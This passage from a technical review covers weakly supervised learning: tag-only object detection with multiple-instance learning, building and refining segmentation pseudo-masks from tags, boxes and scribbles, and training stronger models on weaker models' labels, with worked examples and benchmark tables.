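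Refinement is meant to spread a label from a part to the whole object, but the overlap rule limits how fast it can spread. Suppose a dog fills a 100-by-100-pixel box and the first top region is a 40-by-40 box around its head. The intersection over union of the two boxes is only 0.16, so step 2 labels the correct box as background. Only boxes with less than twice the head box's area can count as "dog" in the first round. Even if the largest of these became the top region each time, the limit would only double with each round, so the correct box could not count as "dog" until the third round.

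The combined OICR had higher average precision than the combined WSDDN for bicycles (63.0 versus 58.3) and motorbikes (64.8 versus 59.0), but lower for cats (34.4 versus 39.2) and dogs (31.3 versus 38.6). Tang and colleagues explain that cats, dogs and people change shape a lot while their heads do not, so the detector still tends to select just the head.

### Tag-only detection today

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Dual-Thresholded Heatmap-Guided Proposal Clustering and Negative Certainty Supervision with Enhanced Base Network* that, a decade later, nearly all tag-only detectors still use WSDDN as their first stage. The common failures are also still the same: detectors find only part of an object or merge neighboring ones. In their tests, the product of WSDDN's two streams scored 34.0 mAP, but the classification stream alone scored 5.0. They criticize WSDDN for having no background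 class, which forces the classification stream to divide a probability of 1 among the object classes even for a patch of sky. They add a background class and train this stream directly with heat maps. VOC 2007, which has fewer than 10,000 images, is also still used as a benchmark, for example in *ElasticFormer* (2026).

The main alternatives to training on tags alone are now methods that use a few boxes or a model already trained on many. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) labels images using detectors that find whatever object a text prompt names. With hand-made labels for only 1% of the images in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a standard detector trained on the result scored 40.5, compared with 40.9 when trained on all the hand-made labels. COCO's score is stricter than the one for VOC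 2007, so these figures aren't comparable with OICR's 47.0. On driving scenes, manual labels were still clearly better. Training on tags alone is hard to justify if you can get boxes for 1% of your images and existing detectors can recognize your kinds of objects.

Tags are still useful for adding classes to a detector. *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (2022) presents Detic, which learns where objects are from images with boxes and learns to name many more kinds of object from images with only tags. For a tagged image, Detic assigns the tag to the largest proposed box, which worked better than the usual approach of assigning it to the box the model scores highest. The largest box is often a poor outline, but it probably contains the object, and choosing it doesn't depend on what the model already recognizes. *State and Scene Enhanced Prototypes for Weakly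 Supervised Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar shift in the field towards mixing tags with some boxes and towards classes missing from the training data.

### Three failures and how to spot them

**The model finds only the head.** A model with this problem predicts tags very well but places boxes poorly. For people, WSDDN scored 94.7 on tags and 10.8 on boxes. Most of the wrong boxes lie entirely inside the object. The problem is worst for animals and people. One remedy is to hide random patches of each training image, so that the classifier can't always rely on the same part. *Weakly Supervised Virus Capsid Detection with Image-Level Annotations in Electron Microscopy Images* (2025) describes this approach, which dates from 2017. Comparing each region with its surroundings also helps for some classes. A version of WSDDN that did this scored 42.0 on dogs, better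 than either of the combined models above.

**Neighboring objects merge.** Two dogs side by side get one large box. The tag "dog" doesn't indicate how many dogs there are, and a box around both contains all the evidence for the tag. Tang and colleagues found that this was the main failure for rigid objects such as cars. Heat maps have the same problem. Guo and colleagues explain that a low cutoff joins adjacent objects into one region, while a high cutoff leaves only a part of each. Counting the predicted boxes in crowded images will reveal the problem.

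Many papers that train only on image tags report correct localization (CorLoc), a score that can hide missed objects. It counts an image as a success if the model's most confident box for a class fits any one object of that class, so a detector that finds only one of two dogs still succeeds on that image. Merging the two dogs into one region does no harm in semantic segmentation, which doesn't separate objects of the same class.

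**A model can mistake context for the object.** Suppose nearly every photograph tagged "train" also shows rails, and few of the others do. Rails then fit the standard assumption about positive and negative bags about as well as trains do. More photographs of the same kind would not help, but photographs of empty tracks correctly tagged "no train" would, because they rule out the rails. Chen and Sun describe methods that similarly use outside data to separate objects from backgrounds that usually appear with them.

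You can test for this failure by checking whether the model still predicts the object in images that show only the context. The same behavior is useful for some tasks. When Zhou and colleagues applied their maps to photographs of human actions, the map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush.

### What one false tag does

MIL depends on the bag labels being true, and a wrong negative label can do more damage than a wrong positive one. If an image without a dog has the tag "dog", pooling will mostly raise the dog score of whichever region already looks most like a dog, perhaps a cat. If an image with a dog has the label "no dog", every region in it becomes a negative example, including the one that fits the dog exactly. In OICR, one such mistake produces about 2,000 wrong or misleading labels. In the locksmith example, a single false "doesn't open the door" would lead the locksmith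 to rule out every key with the correct shape.

The false "no dog" tag also has a stronger effect on a model that has already learned something. Suppose the regions again have scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and training uses noisy-or with the usual logarithmic loss. A correct "dog" tag pushes the three scores up with strengths of 0.78, 0.10 and 0.09, which are the earlier derivatives divided by the image score of 0.928. A false "no dog" tag pushes them down with strengths of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, 1.25 and 1.11, about 13 times as strong for each region.

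The model can tolerate a modest number of random false tags. If 10% of dog photographs are tagged "no dog" at random, the image score for a dog photograph should settle near 0.9, still far above the score for a photograph without dogs. But annotators are more likely to miss a small dog in the background than a large one in front, so the errors depend on the input. If they nearly always miss small dogs, the model learns that small dogs are background.

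This problem is hard to see in benchmark results. Tag-only experiments on VOC 2007 keep the class names from its box annotations and leave out the boxes, so the tags are much cleaner than ones collected from, say, image search results. Guo and colleagues treat the classes missing from an image's tags as "absolutely reliable" evidence about regions that other methods ignore. That is reasonable on VOC, but with unreliable tags it would give each wrongly missing tag even more influence. Before using MIL on your own tags, it is worth checking a sample of images that lack a given tag to see whether the object is there.

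### When the weak labeler judges groups

MIL could also apply to weak-to-strong generalization if the weak labeler judges groups of items and the student has to judge single items. For example, a small model might report whether a 50-line program contains a bug, but not where. The program would be the bag and its lines would be the instances, and a larger model would learn to find the faulty line. The small model's labels would be both inexact, because they cover the whole program, and inaccurate, because some would be wrong.

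However, MIL relies most on the negative labels, and a weak labeler's negatives are likely to be its worst labels. A small model will tend to miss subtle bugs, and each miss labels every line of the program as correct. The misses depend on the input, so the student would learn to overlook the very bugs we need a stronger model to find. Automated tests have the same weakness, since a failed test is good evidence of a bug but passing every test is poor evidence that there is none. Training only on the failures doesn't solve this, because with no negative bags the student could satisfy every label by calling all lines faulty.

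Group labels are also a bad idea if the weak labeler produces them by judging one item at a time. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct lines and its errors are independent. It would flag 64% of correct 50-line programs, so training on its judgments of individual lines would be better. MIL makes sense only if the labeler is more reliable about the group than about the items, particularly when it finds nothing wrong.

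None of the studies described so far tested this arrangement. The teachers in Burns and colleagues' experiments labeled each example separately, and none of the MIL studies above used bag labels from a model weaker than the student.

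## Building and refining pseudo-masks from tags, boxes and scribbles

A class activation map gives a rough location for an object, but a segmentation network needs a class for every pixel of its training images. Most methods get there in three stages:

1. Mark seed regions, meaning pixels that probably belong to a class.
2. Refine the seeds into a pseudo-mask that labels the whole image.
3. Train an ordinary segmentation network on the pseudo-masks as if people had drawn them.

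The trained network then works on new photographs that have no tags, boxes or scribbles. Chen and Sun also describe single-stage methods, in which one branch of a network produces pseudo-masks and another learns from them. Separate stages usually give better masks because they allow more careful refinement and a stronger final network.

### What each label guarantees

Colamonaco, Florea and Maene (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization*, write each label as a logical formula about the pixels and train a network to make that formula probable. Suppose that, for the 2-by-2 image in which the cat fills every pixel except the bottom right, the network currently gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 at the top left, 0.6 at the top right, 0.5 at the bottom left and 0.2 at the bottom right.

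A cat tag guarantees that at least one pixel is cat. If we treat the pixels as independent, the predicted probability of at least one cat pixel is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.984, the same noisy-or calculation that some tag-only classifiers use for pooling. The loss is the negative logarithm of this, 0.016. The network therefore has almost nothing left to learn from the tag, although its predictions for two of the three cat pixels are still uncertain. The absence of a tag is more informative, because it rules out a class everywhere in the image. *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Li and Boykov, 2026), for example, gives every untagged class a probability of zero at every pixel.

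If annotators have boxed every object, everything outside the boxes is background. If a box is also tight, each of its rows and columns contains at least one pixel of the object. With p as the probability of "cat" at each pixel, the tightness condition has a probability of roughly

$$P(\text{box}) \approx \prod_{\text{rows } i}\Big(1-\prod_j (1-p_{ij})\Big)\;\prod_{\text{columns } j}\Big(1-\prod_i (1-p_{ij})\Big)$$

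For a tight box around the whole 2-by-2 image, the two rows give 0.96 and 0.60 and the two columns give 0.95 and 0.68. The product is 0.37 and the loss is 0.99, about 60 times the loss from the tag. (The formula treats rows and columns as independent, although they share pixels. The exact probability here is 0.43, and the approximation improves as predictions get closer to 0 or 1.)

Training on the tag mostly raises the score of the top-left pixel, which the network already recognizes, while training on the box raises the scores of the other three more. This counteracts the network's tendency to find only an animal's head. However, it also raises the score of the bottom-right pixel, which is background, because the box doesn't show which pixel in the bottom row belongs to the object.

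A scribble gives the class of the marked pixels and leaves the rest open. A point is a scribble of minimal length. The simplest loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities at the marked pixels. If the scribble marks the top left as cat and the bottom right as background, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.33, and the other two pixels get no training signal at all. Zhang and Boykov (2025), in *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation*, therefore start from a loss with two further terms. In one of the versions they test, it is

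$$L = -\sum_{i\in S}\ln p_i(y_i)\;+\;\eta\sum_{i\notin S}H(p_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

The first term covers the set S of scribbled pixels. The second is the entropy of the predictions elsewhere, which is low when the network commits to one class. The third is the smoothness term, which penalizes neighboring pixels i and j for having different predictions. Its weight w depends on how similar their colors I are:

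$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert I_i-I_j\rVert^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

With δ = 9, two neighbors whose colors differ by 9 units have a weight of 0.61, and two that differ by 27 have a weight of 0.01. The penalty for changing class is therefore high within an evenly colored patch and almost zero at a sharp edge, so the scribble's class tends to spread outward until it reaches an edge.

The scribbles in these experiments cover about 3% of the pixels, and shortening them lowered accuracy. A small network reached 71.2 mIoU on PASCAL VOC with full-length scribbles, 67.8 with half-length scribbles and 59.0 with scribbles of length zero, which are essentially points.

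### Seed regions

Annotators who draw scribbles or points provide the seeds themselves. With only tags, the seeds usually come from thresholding a class activation map. *Background Noise Reduction of Attention Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Fujimori, Oono and Shishibori, 2024) uses a typical rule, which rescales each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and gives each pixel the class with the highest value there. If that value is below the threshold, the pixel becomes background. The rule needs a threshold because the classifier has learned maps for classes such as cat and sofa but none for background.

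Suppose a photograph has the tags "cat" and "sofa", and a pixel on the cat's paw has a value of 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for sofa. A threshold of 0.3 labels the pixel as cat, but a threshold of 0.4 labels it as background. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 keeps the paw, but also labels a patch of wall as sofa if its sofa value is 0.22. Chen and Sun describe two methods that fix the threshold by hand and one that learns it during training. Finding the threshold with the best mIoU requires ground-truth masks, which aren't available when the images have only tags.

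Other methods refine the class activation maps themselves. Transformer networks relate every patch of an image to every other patch, which helps the map cover whole objects but lets in background. TransCAM, a method of this kind, multiplies the class activation map by an attention map. Fujimori and colleagues include this combined map in the classifier's training loss so that training can suppress the background. This raised the seeds' mIoU on the VOC training images from 64.9 to 66.2.

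Many recent methods take their seeds from a model trained on images and captions, most often OpenAI's CLIP. They compare the model's representation of a word such as "cat" with its representation of each image patch, and the similarities form the heat map. Li and Boykov do this with dino.txt, which adds caption training to image features from the DINO family. They also compare each patch with background words such as "grass" and "sky" and use the best match as the background score, which replaces the threshold with a list of words. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement*, report that the maps are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The maps are also blurry because each value covers a whole patch, for example 16 by 16 pixels.

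### Refining with color and affinity

A conditional random field (CRF) chooses labels for all pixels together so that they fit both the heat map and the colors in the image. It looks for the labeling with the lowest total cost:

$$E(y) = -\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,[\,y_i\neq y_j\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two pixels have different labels and 0 otherwise. Suppose the heat map gives a pixel a 40% probability of cat and 60% of background, and four similarly colored neighbors are labeled cat. With λ = 0.2 and weights of 1, labeling the pixel background gives a total of 0.51 + 0.80 = 1.31, while labeling it cat gives 0.92. The CRF therefore changes the pixel to cat. If the neighbors had very different colors, their weights would be close to 0 and the pixel would stay background. DenseCRF, the version in common use, compares every pair of pixels in the image instead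 of only adjacent ones.

The CRF works when objects differ in color from their surroundings. If a white cat is on a white sofa, the CRF can spread the "cat" label over correctly labeled parts of the sofa.

Learned affinity replaces color with a prediction of whether two nearby pixels belong to the same class. Chen and Sun describe how a method called PSA does this:

1. Use the initial heat map to label pairs of nearby pixels as same class or different class.
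2. Train a network on these pairs to predict the affinity of any two adjacent pixels.
3. Turn the affinities into a transition matrix, which gives the share of its new value that each pixel takes from each neighbor.
4. Multiply the heat map by this matrix several times, a procedure known as a random walk.

Training on a heat map that itself needs correcting can work because the map is often right within a small area, even when it misses most of the object. The network can apply what it learns there to the rest.

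For example, suppose three pixels in a row, on a cat's ear, its back and the sofa, have values of 1, 0.2 and 0. The affinity is 0.9 between ear and back, 0.1 between back and sofa, and 1 between each pixel and itself. After one step of the random walk the values are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.02, and after two they are 0.59, 0.56 and 0.07. The back's value has risen from a fifth of the ear's to nearly equal to it, so most thresholds would now include both pixels or neither. The sofa's value is also rising, and would catch up if the walk ran long enough.

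The random walk mainly recovers parts of an object that the heat map missed. It can't detect wrong seeds, so if the map for "train" covers the rails, the walk will tend to fill in the rails. It can also be slow, and some later methods take the affinities from a transformer's attention instead.

### Refining with SAM

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns an outline. Meta trained it on more than a billion masks from 11 million images. SAM doesn't name what it outlines, so methods that use tags must connect them to the outlines. One way is to have SAM outline everything in the image and give each outline the class whose heat map overlaps it most. Another is to use the peaks of the heat map as point prompts. Chen and Sun instead give the tags to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text names, and use those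 boxes as prompts.

The quality of SAM's pseudo-masks depends on the type of label used to make the prompt. Colamonaco and colleagues list the masks' mIoU on the VOC training images as 61.9 from tags, 71.7 from points, 89.7 from scribbles and 91.5 from boxes. Fujimori and colleagues reached 71.3 from tags without SAM, so accurate outlines help little if the method picks the wrong ones. Zhang and Zhang warn that assigning classes to outlines afterwards can amplify errors in the heat map. They add that SAM often splits objects with several components, such as bicycles, into separate pieces.

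Boxes and scribbles can also correct SAM itself. Colamonaco and colleagues fine-tuned the part of SAM that draws the masks, using the formulas for boxes and scribbles and some general rules about shapes. One rule is that adjacent pixels in the same superpixel, a small group of similar-looking pixels, should have the same class. With boxes and scribbles, this raised the pseudo-masks' score from 91.8 to 94.5, whereas fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it to 88.4. Removing the superpixel rule lowered the score by 3.5 points, and removing the scribbles lowered it by 2.8. Removing the tightness formula lowered it by only 0.7, because the box prompts and the background formula already provide most of the same information.

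The gain was much larger on photographs of the retina, where the task is to outline the optic disc and the smaller cup inside it. Results are given as Dice scores, which are twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, scored 47.7 when prompted with somewhat loose boxes. Fine-tuning with the formulas, on boxes and points but no masks, raised this to 87.5, close to the 88.7 that MedSAM reached after training on full masks. Much of this gain depended on a rule that a round structure doesn't reach the corners of its box. Without the rule, mIoU on the training images fell from 77.9 to 32.5. Objects with irregular shapes may have no equivalent rule.

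### Scores after each stage

Fujimori and colleagues report mIoU through the whole pipeline. They refine their seeds with PSA and train a DeepLab segmentation network with a ResNet-38 backbone.

| Stage | Images scored | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Training | 66.2 | 47.4 |
| After the affinity random walk | Training | 71.3 | 50.6 |
| Final segmentation network | Validation | 70.5 | 45.9 |
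| Final segmentation network | Test | 71.1 | not given |

They also apply a CRF after the random walk but give no separate score for it. The random walk adds 5.1 points on VOC and 3.2 on COCO. The network's scores come from images it did not train on, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. We therefore can't tell from the drop from 71.3 to 70.5 whether the network is better or worse than its pseudo-masks.

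Scores also vary widely between classes. On the VOC validation images, the final network scored 87.7 on cats and 87.0 on buses, but 35.8 on bicycles and 32.5 on chairs. Per-class scores are therefore more useful than the average for anyone who needs to segment thin or cluttered objects.

Better pseudo-masks don't always lead to a better network. In the comparison by Colamonaco and colleagues, SAM's point-based masks were almost 10 points better than its tag-based ones on the training images, but the network trained on the point-based masks scored 69.0 on the validation images, while the one trained on the tag-based masks scored 71.1. This may be because a network recovers from some kinds of error more easily than others.

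### Fixed masks, soft labels or a boundary loss

Training on a fixed pseudo-mask is the simplest option, since it works with any segmentation network and standard cross-entropy. But the mask gives every pixel a single class, however uncertain the heat map was. For example, if the map gives a dog pixel 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the pseudo-mask labels it "cat". If the network then predicts dog with 99% probability and cat with 1%, its loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the network becomes more certain of dog.

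Keeping the 0.6 and 0.4 as a soft label doesn't solve this on its own, because standard cross-entropy is lowest when the network copies the label, so the network learns to be unsure. Both Zhang and Boykov and Li and Boykov use collision cross-entropy instead:

$$-\ln\sum_c y(c)\,p(c)$$

Here y(c) is the soft label and p(c) is the prediction for class c. The sum is the probability that a class drawn from the label and a class drawn from the prediction are the same. In the example, predicting dog at 99% now gives a loss of 0.91, and predicting cat at 99% gives 0.51. The wrong answer still has the lower loss, but the difference is small enough for evidence from neighboring pixels to reverse it. If the label were 0.5 for each class, every prediction would have the same loss and the pixel's label would have no influence.

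In soft self-labeling, the labels change during training. Zhang and Boykov's method alternates between two steps. With the network fixed, it computes soft pseudo-labels that match the scribbles, stay close to the network's predictions and vary smoothly between neighbors. With the pseudo-labels fixed, it trains the network on them. Both steps lower the same loss, so the procedure converges, which many earlier alternating methods don't guarantee.

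They compared soft self-labeling with the alternatives on scribbles, using a DeepLabV3+ network with a small MobileNetV2 backbone. Minimizing the smoothness loss directly gave 67.0 mIoU when the loss compared only adjacent pixels and 69.5 when it also compared distant ones. Self-labeling with a single class per pixel gave 69.6, and soft self-labeling did slightly better at 71.1.

They also report that scribbles outperform full masks in some settings. With a larger ResNet-101 backbone and 12 images per training batch, scribbles scored 77.7 and full masks 76.6. With 16 images per batch, full masks scored 78.9 and scribbles 78.1. With a vision transformer, full masks scored 81.4 and scribbles 80.9. It's safer to say that scribbles score within about a point of full masks.

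Li and Boykov's method, DS-CRF, puts the boundaries into the loss instead of using them to correct the labels. It turns the heat maps from dino.txt into fixed soft labels, which enter the loss through collision cross-entropy. The smoothness term gives two adjacent pixels a weight of 0 if one of SAM's outlines runs between them and 1 otherwise. The class can therefore change at an outline but doesn't have to, so the network can ignore an outline that cuts a bicycle in half. If the heat map for "cat" spills over onto a dog, the loss still pushes the whole dog towards one class, but it doesn't fix in advance which one.

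The method worked well only after they widened SAM's outlines. With the original outlines, it reached 50.6 on the VOC validation images, about the same as with color differences (50.8). With outlines widened by a 5-by-5 window, it reached 77.8. They think widening helps because pixels on an edge mix the colors of both sides and SAM assigns them arbitrarily, which makes the training signal there inconsistent.

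In another comparison, standard cross-entropy with one class per pixel reached 40.2, while collision cross-entropy reached 74.6 with soft labels and 77.8 with rescaled soft labels. The 40.2 is probably not typical of fixed pseudo-masks, because the comparison used the same smoothness settings throughout and other methods reach well over 70 with refined, fixed masks. DS-CRF is also hard to train. The smoothness term can outweigh the labels and make the network predict background everywhere, so Li and Boykov first train the network to copy the soft labels and then use a different smoothness weight for each class.

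SAM's masks from boxes or scribbles on ordinary photographs are accurate enough to make fixed pseudo-masks a reasonable default. Soft self-labeling makes sense for scribbles on images that SAM segments poorly, because it needs no outside segmentation model. Heat maps made from tags alone contain many errors, so soft labels and a boundary loss can improve results most there. Some methods combine these approaches. For example, Colamonaco and colleagues use a boundary rule to fine-tune SAM, then train a network on its fixed masks.

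### Results on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO

The table gives some of the strongest 2025 and 2026 results that Li and Boykov, Colamonaco and colleagues, and Zhang and Boykov report or list. PCRE, ExCEL and SemPLeS are 2025 methods that learn from tags. SemPLeS learns text prompts for CLIP that describe the background around each class and trains Mask2Former, a strong segmentation architecture, on the resulting masks.

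| Labels | Method | Outside models | Final network | VOC val | VOC test | COCO val |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | PCRE | None | ViT-B | 75.5 | 75.9 | 47.2 |
| Tags | ExCEL | CLIP | CLIP | 78.4 | 78.5 | 50.3 |
| Tags | SemPLeS | CLIP | Mask2Former, Swin-L | 83.4 | 82.9 | not listed |
| Tags | Li and Boykov (DS-CRF) | dino.txt, SAM | DINOv3 ViT-L | 81.1 | 81.0 | 56.5 |
| Scribbles | Zhang and Boykov | None | ViT-B, linear decoder | 80.9 | not given | not given |
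| Boxes and scribbles | Colamonaco and colleagues | SAM | Mask2Former, Swin-L | 88.6 | 89.1 | not given |
| Full masks | Mask2Former | None | Mask2Former | 86.0 | 86.1 | not listed |

The DS-CRF scores use test-time augmentation, running the network on enlarged and mirrored copies of each test image. Without it, DS-CRF scores 77.8 on VOC and 53.7 on COCO. Li and Boykov also kept the version of the network that did best on the validation images, which can inflate the validation score. Their VOC test score is almost identical, which is reassuring, but they give no test score for COCO. Their VOC comparison leaves out the Mask2Former methods, so the best VOC result from tags in the table is from SemPLeS.

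The 88.6 from boxes and scribbles is higher than the score for full masks. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest this is partly because their pseudo-masks sometimes capture thin structures that the VOC masks omit. However, they pretrained their Mask2Former backbone on instance masks from COCO, whose 80 classes include all 20 of VOC's. The margin over full masks means little unless both networks started from the same weights. With an older network, DeepLabV2, their method scored higher than full masks on the validation set (79.7 vs. 77.7) but lower on the test set (78.5 vs. 79.7).

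### From coarse labels to inaccurate ones

Once the pseudo-masks exist, the problem of coarse labels has become one of inaccurate labels. The tag "cat" left many masks open, while the pseudo-mask picks one of them, usually with some pixels wrong. In the earlier notation, the label has changed from s = g(y) to

$$\tilde{y} = f(x, s)$$

which is a model's guess from the image x and the tag, box or scribble s. As with a weak labeler's output, the errors depend on the image, so the segmentation network can learn them.

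A pseudo-mask may also contain information that was never in s. Tags can't show where a cat ends, so when SAM provides the outline, that information comes from the billion masks in its training data. When CLIP provides the heat map, the information comes from captions. Chen and Sun tested a combination of Grounding DINO and SAM, which Li and Boykov list at 54.6 on COCO, 7 points above PCRE, which uses neither model. The final networks differ, so the outside models may not account for the whole gap, but a high score from "tags" can depend more on those models than on the tags. The score may also not carry over to other kinds of images. Zhang and Zhang find that CLIP needs fine-tuning for remote sensing and medical images because its general training matches them poorly.

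The segmentation network is now a student trained on a teacher's imperfect masks, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but the teacher isn't necessarily the weaker model. The fine-tuned SAM made masks with an mIoU of 94.5 on the VOC training images, while a DeepLabV2 trained on full masks scored 77.7 on new images. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the images differ and SAM was given boxes. Still, judged against the student's strong ceiling, SAM with boxes is very unlikely to be a weak labeler, though a class activation map with a poorly chosen threshold could well be one.

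## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Pseudo-masks often come from a teacher that is better at the task than the network trained on them, whereas researchers running weak-to-strong experiments deliberately choose a teacher that is worse than its student. Most weak-to-strong experiments on images use classification.

### The procedure

The three training runs need labeled images divided into parts that don't overlap. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, did this with DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as clip art and sketches. They treated each style as a separate task. For clip art, the steps were:

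1. Fine-tune a small image classifier on 33,525 images with ground truth. This is the teacher.
2. Set aside 20% of the other 14,604 images, about 2,900, for testing.
3. Have the teacher label the remaining 11,700 or so, and hide their ground truth.
4. Train the student, OpenAI's CLIP, on 80% of the teacher's labels alone. That is about 27 images per class. Choose the training settings with the other 20%, again using the teacher's labels.
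5. Train the student on the ground truth of the images from step 3. This gives the strong ceiling.
6. Score the teacher, the student and the ceiling on the test images.

(The paper describes the scoring in step 6 as using all 14,604 images, which would include the student's training images. It presumably means the 20%.)

Step 3 uses images the teacher hasn't trained on because classifiers are usually more accurate on their own training images. Suppose a teacher gets 95% of its training images right but only 75% of new ones. A student that learns from its labels for the training images might score 80% on new ones. The student would seem to have beaten its teacher, but it learned from labels that were 95% correct. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the teacher on half of each dataset and had it label the other half. They also kept related items, such as questions that share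 a premise, in the same half.

The ceiling should use the same student, images and training method as step 4. Otherwise the difference between the two scores partly reflects something other than the labels.

### What each choice changes

**Soft or hard labels.** The teacher can pass on its probability for every class (a soft label) or only its top class (a hard label). On DomainNet, the teachers averaged 58.5%. Their students, linear classifiers on top of CLIP, averaged 61.1% with soft labels and 57.7% with hard ones. With hard labels, the student scored below its teacher in five of the six styles.

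Held-out images are also better for soft labels. A classifier is often nearly certain about images it trained on, so its soft labels for those images are almost the same as hard ones.

Training only a new final layer is much faster than full fine-tuning because it leaves the student's features unchanged. Burns and colleagues found the same overall pattern with both methods, although full fine-tuning gave better results. They also tried training the final layer before the rest and restricting how much fine-tuning could change each layer, but neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning. On DomainNet, the tuning method mattered less than the kind of label. With soft labels, a linear classifier averaged 61.1% and prompt tuning, which adjusts the text input to CLIP, averaged 60.8%.

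**How long to train.** When the teacher was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that moment requires ground truth. Stopping when the student best agreed with held-out labels from the teacher was about 10 points worse, probably because that criterion favors students that copy the teacher.

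**Pretrained and untrained students.** In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested students taken from hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their teachers, and the gains appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. This supports the idea that the teacher's labels bring out knowledge the student already has. The paper acknowledges that other theoretical work finds gains without pretraining, for example from strong regularization, and some of the image experiments below also found them.

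### The confidence loss

A student trained only to match its teacher loses accuracy whenever it was right and the teacher wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own prediction:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the student's predicted probabilities for image x, f_w(x) is the teacher's label, f̂(x) is the student's own prediction turned into a hard label, and CE is cross-entropy. The loss equals the cross-entropy against a single mixed label that weights the teacher's label by 1 − α and the student's hard label by α.

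For example, suppose the photograph shows a dog, the teacher gives 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the student gives 0.9 for dog. Without the extra term, training moves the student's probability for dog towards 0.4, so the student would eventually answer "cat". With α = 0.5, the mixed label for dog is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the student keeps its correct answer. If the teacher had been certain of cat, α = 0.5 would have given a tie, and the student would have needed a larger α to keep answering "dog".

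Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, with a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. This makes sense because a student's predictions on a new task mean little until it has learned the task from the teacher's labels. Because their language tasks had two balanced classes, they also set the cutoff for a positive prediction in each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as positive. This keeps the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example, but it is hard to apply to tasks with many classes.

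With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also barely helped when the teacher's errors were very easy to copy. When Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to the text of each question, average PGR was close to zero without the loss and about 5% with it.

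### AdaptConf

The confidence loss gives every image the same α, which somebody has to choose. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight β(x) that depends on the image. (This is a different paper from the 2025 object-detection work by Guo, He and colleagues.) They call the method AdaptConf:

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

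The new symbol, f̂_w(x), is the teacher's label turned into a hard one. Cross-entropy with a hard label is the negative logarithm of the probability for that class, so the formula simplifies. If p_s is the student's probability for its own top class and p_t is its probability for the teacher's top class, then

$$\beta(x) = \frac{p_t}{p_s + p_t}$$

When the student and the teacher choose the same class, β is 0.5. When they disagree, p_t is smaller than p_s, so β is below 0.5. The more confidently the student disagrees, the smaller β gets and the more weight the teacher's label gets.

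This is the opposite of what the paper says the weight is for. Guo and colleagues want the student to rely on its own predictions when it is confident. In the dog example, the formula works out as follows if training treats β as a constant at each step:

| Loss | Weight on the student's prediction | Mixed label for dog, student at 0.90 | Mixed label for dog, student at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
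| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AdaptConf | 0.10, then 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

AdaptConf pulls a very confident student most of the way to the teacher's label but leaves a less confident student closer to its own answer. As the student's probability for dog falls from 0.90, β rises, and if the student trained on this image alone, the two would balance at a probability of about 0.63. The student would still answer dog, but with much less confidence.

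Guo and colleagues plotted β during training and found that it was exactly 0.5 for more and more images as the student came to agree with the teacher, which fits the simplified formula. Anyone who reuses AdaptConf should check which behavior their code implements. Capping the student's weight at one half limits the damage when the student's predictions are poor.

### Early tests on images

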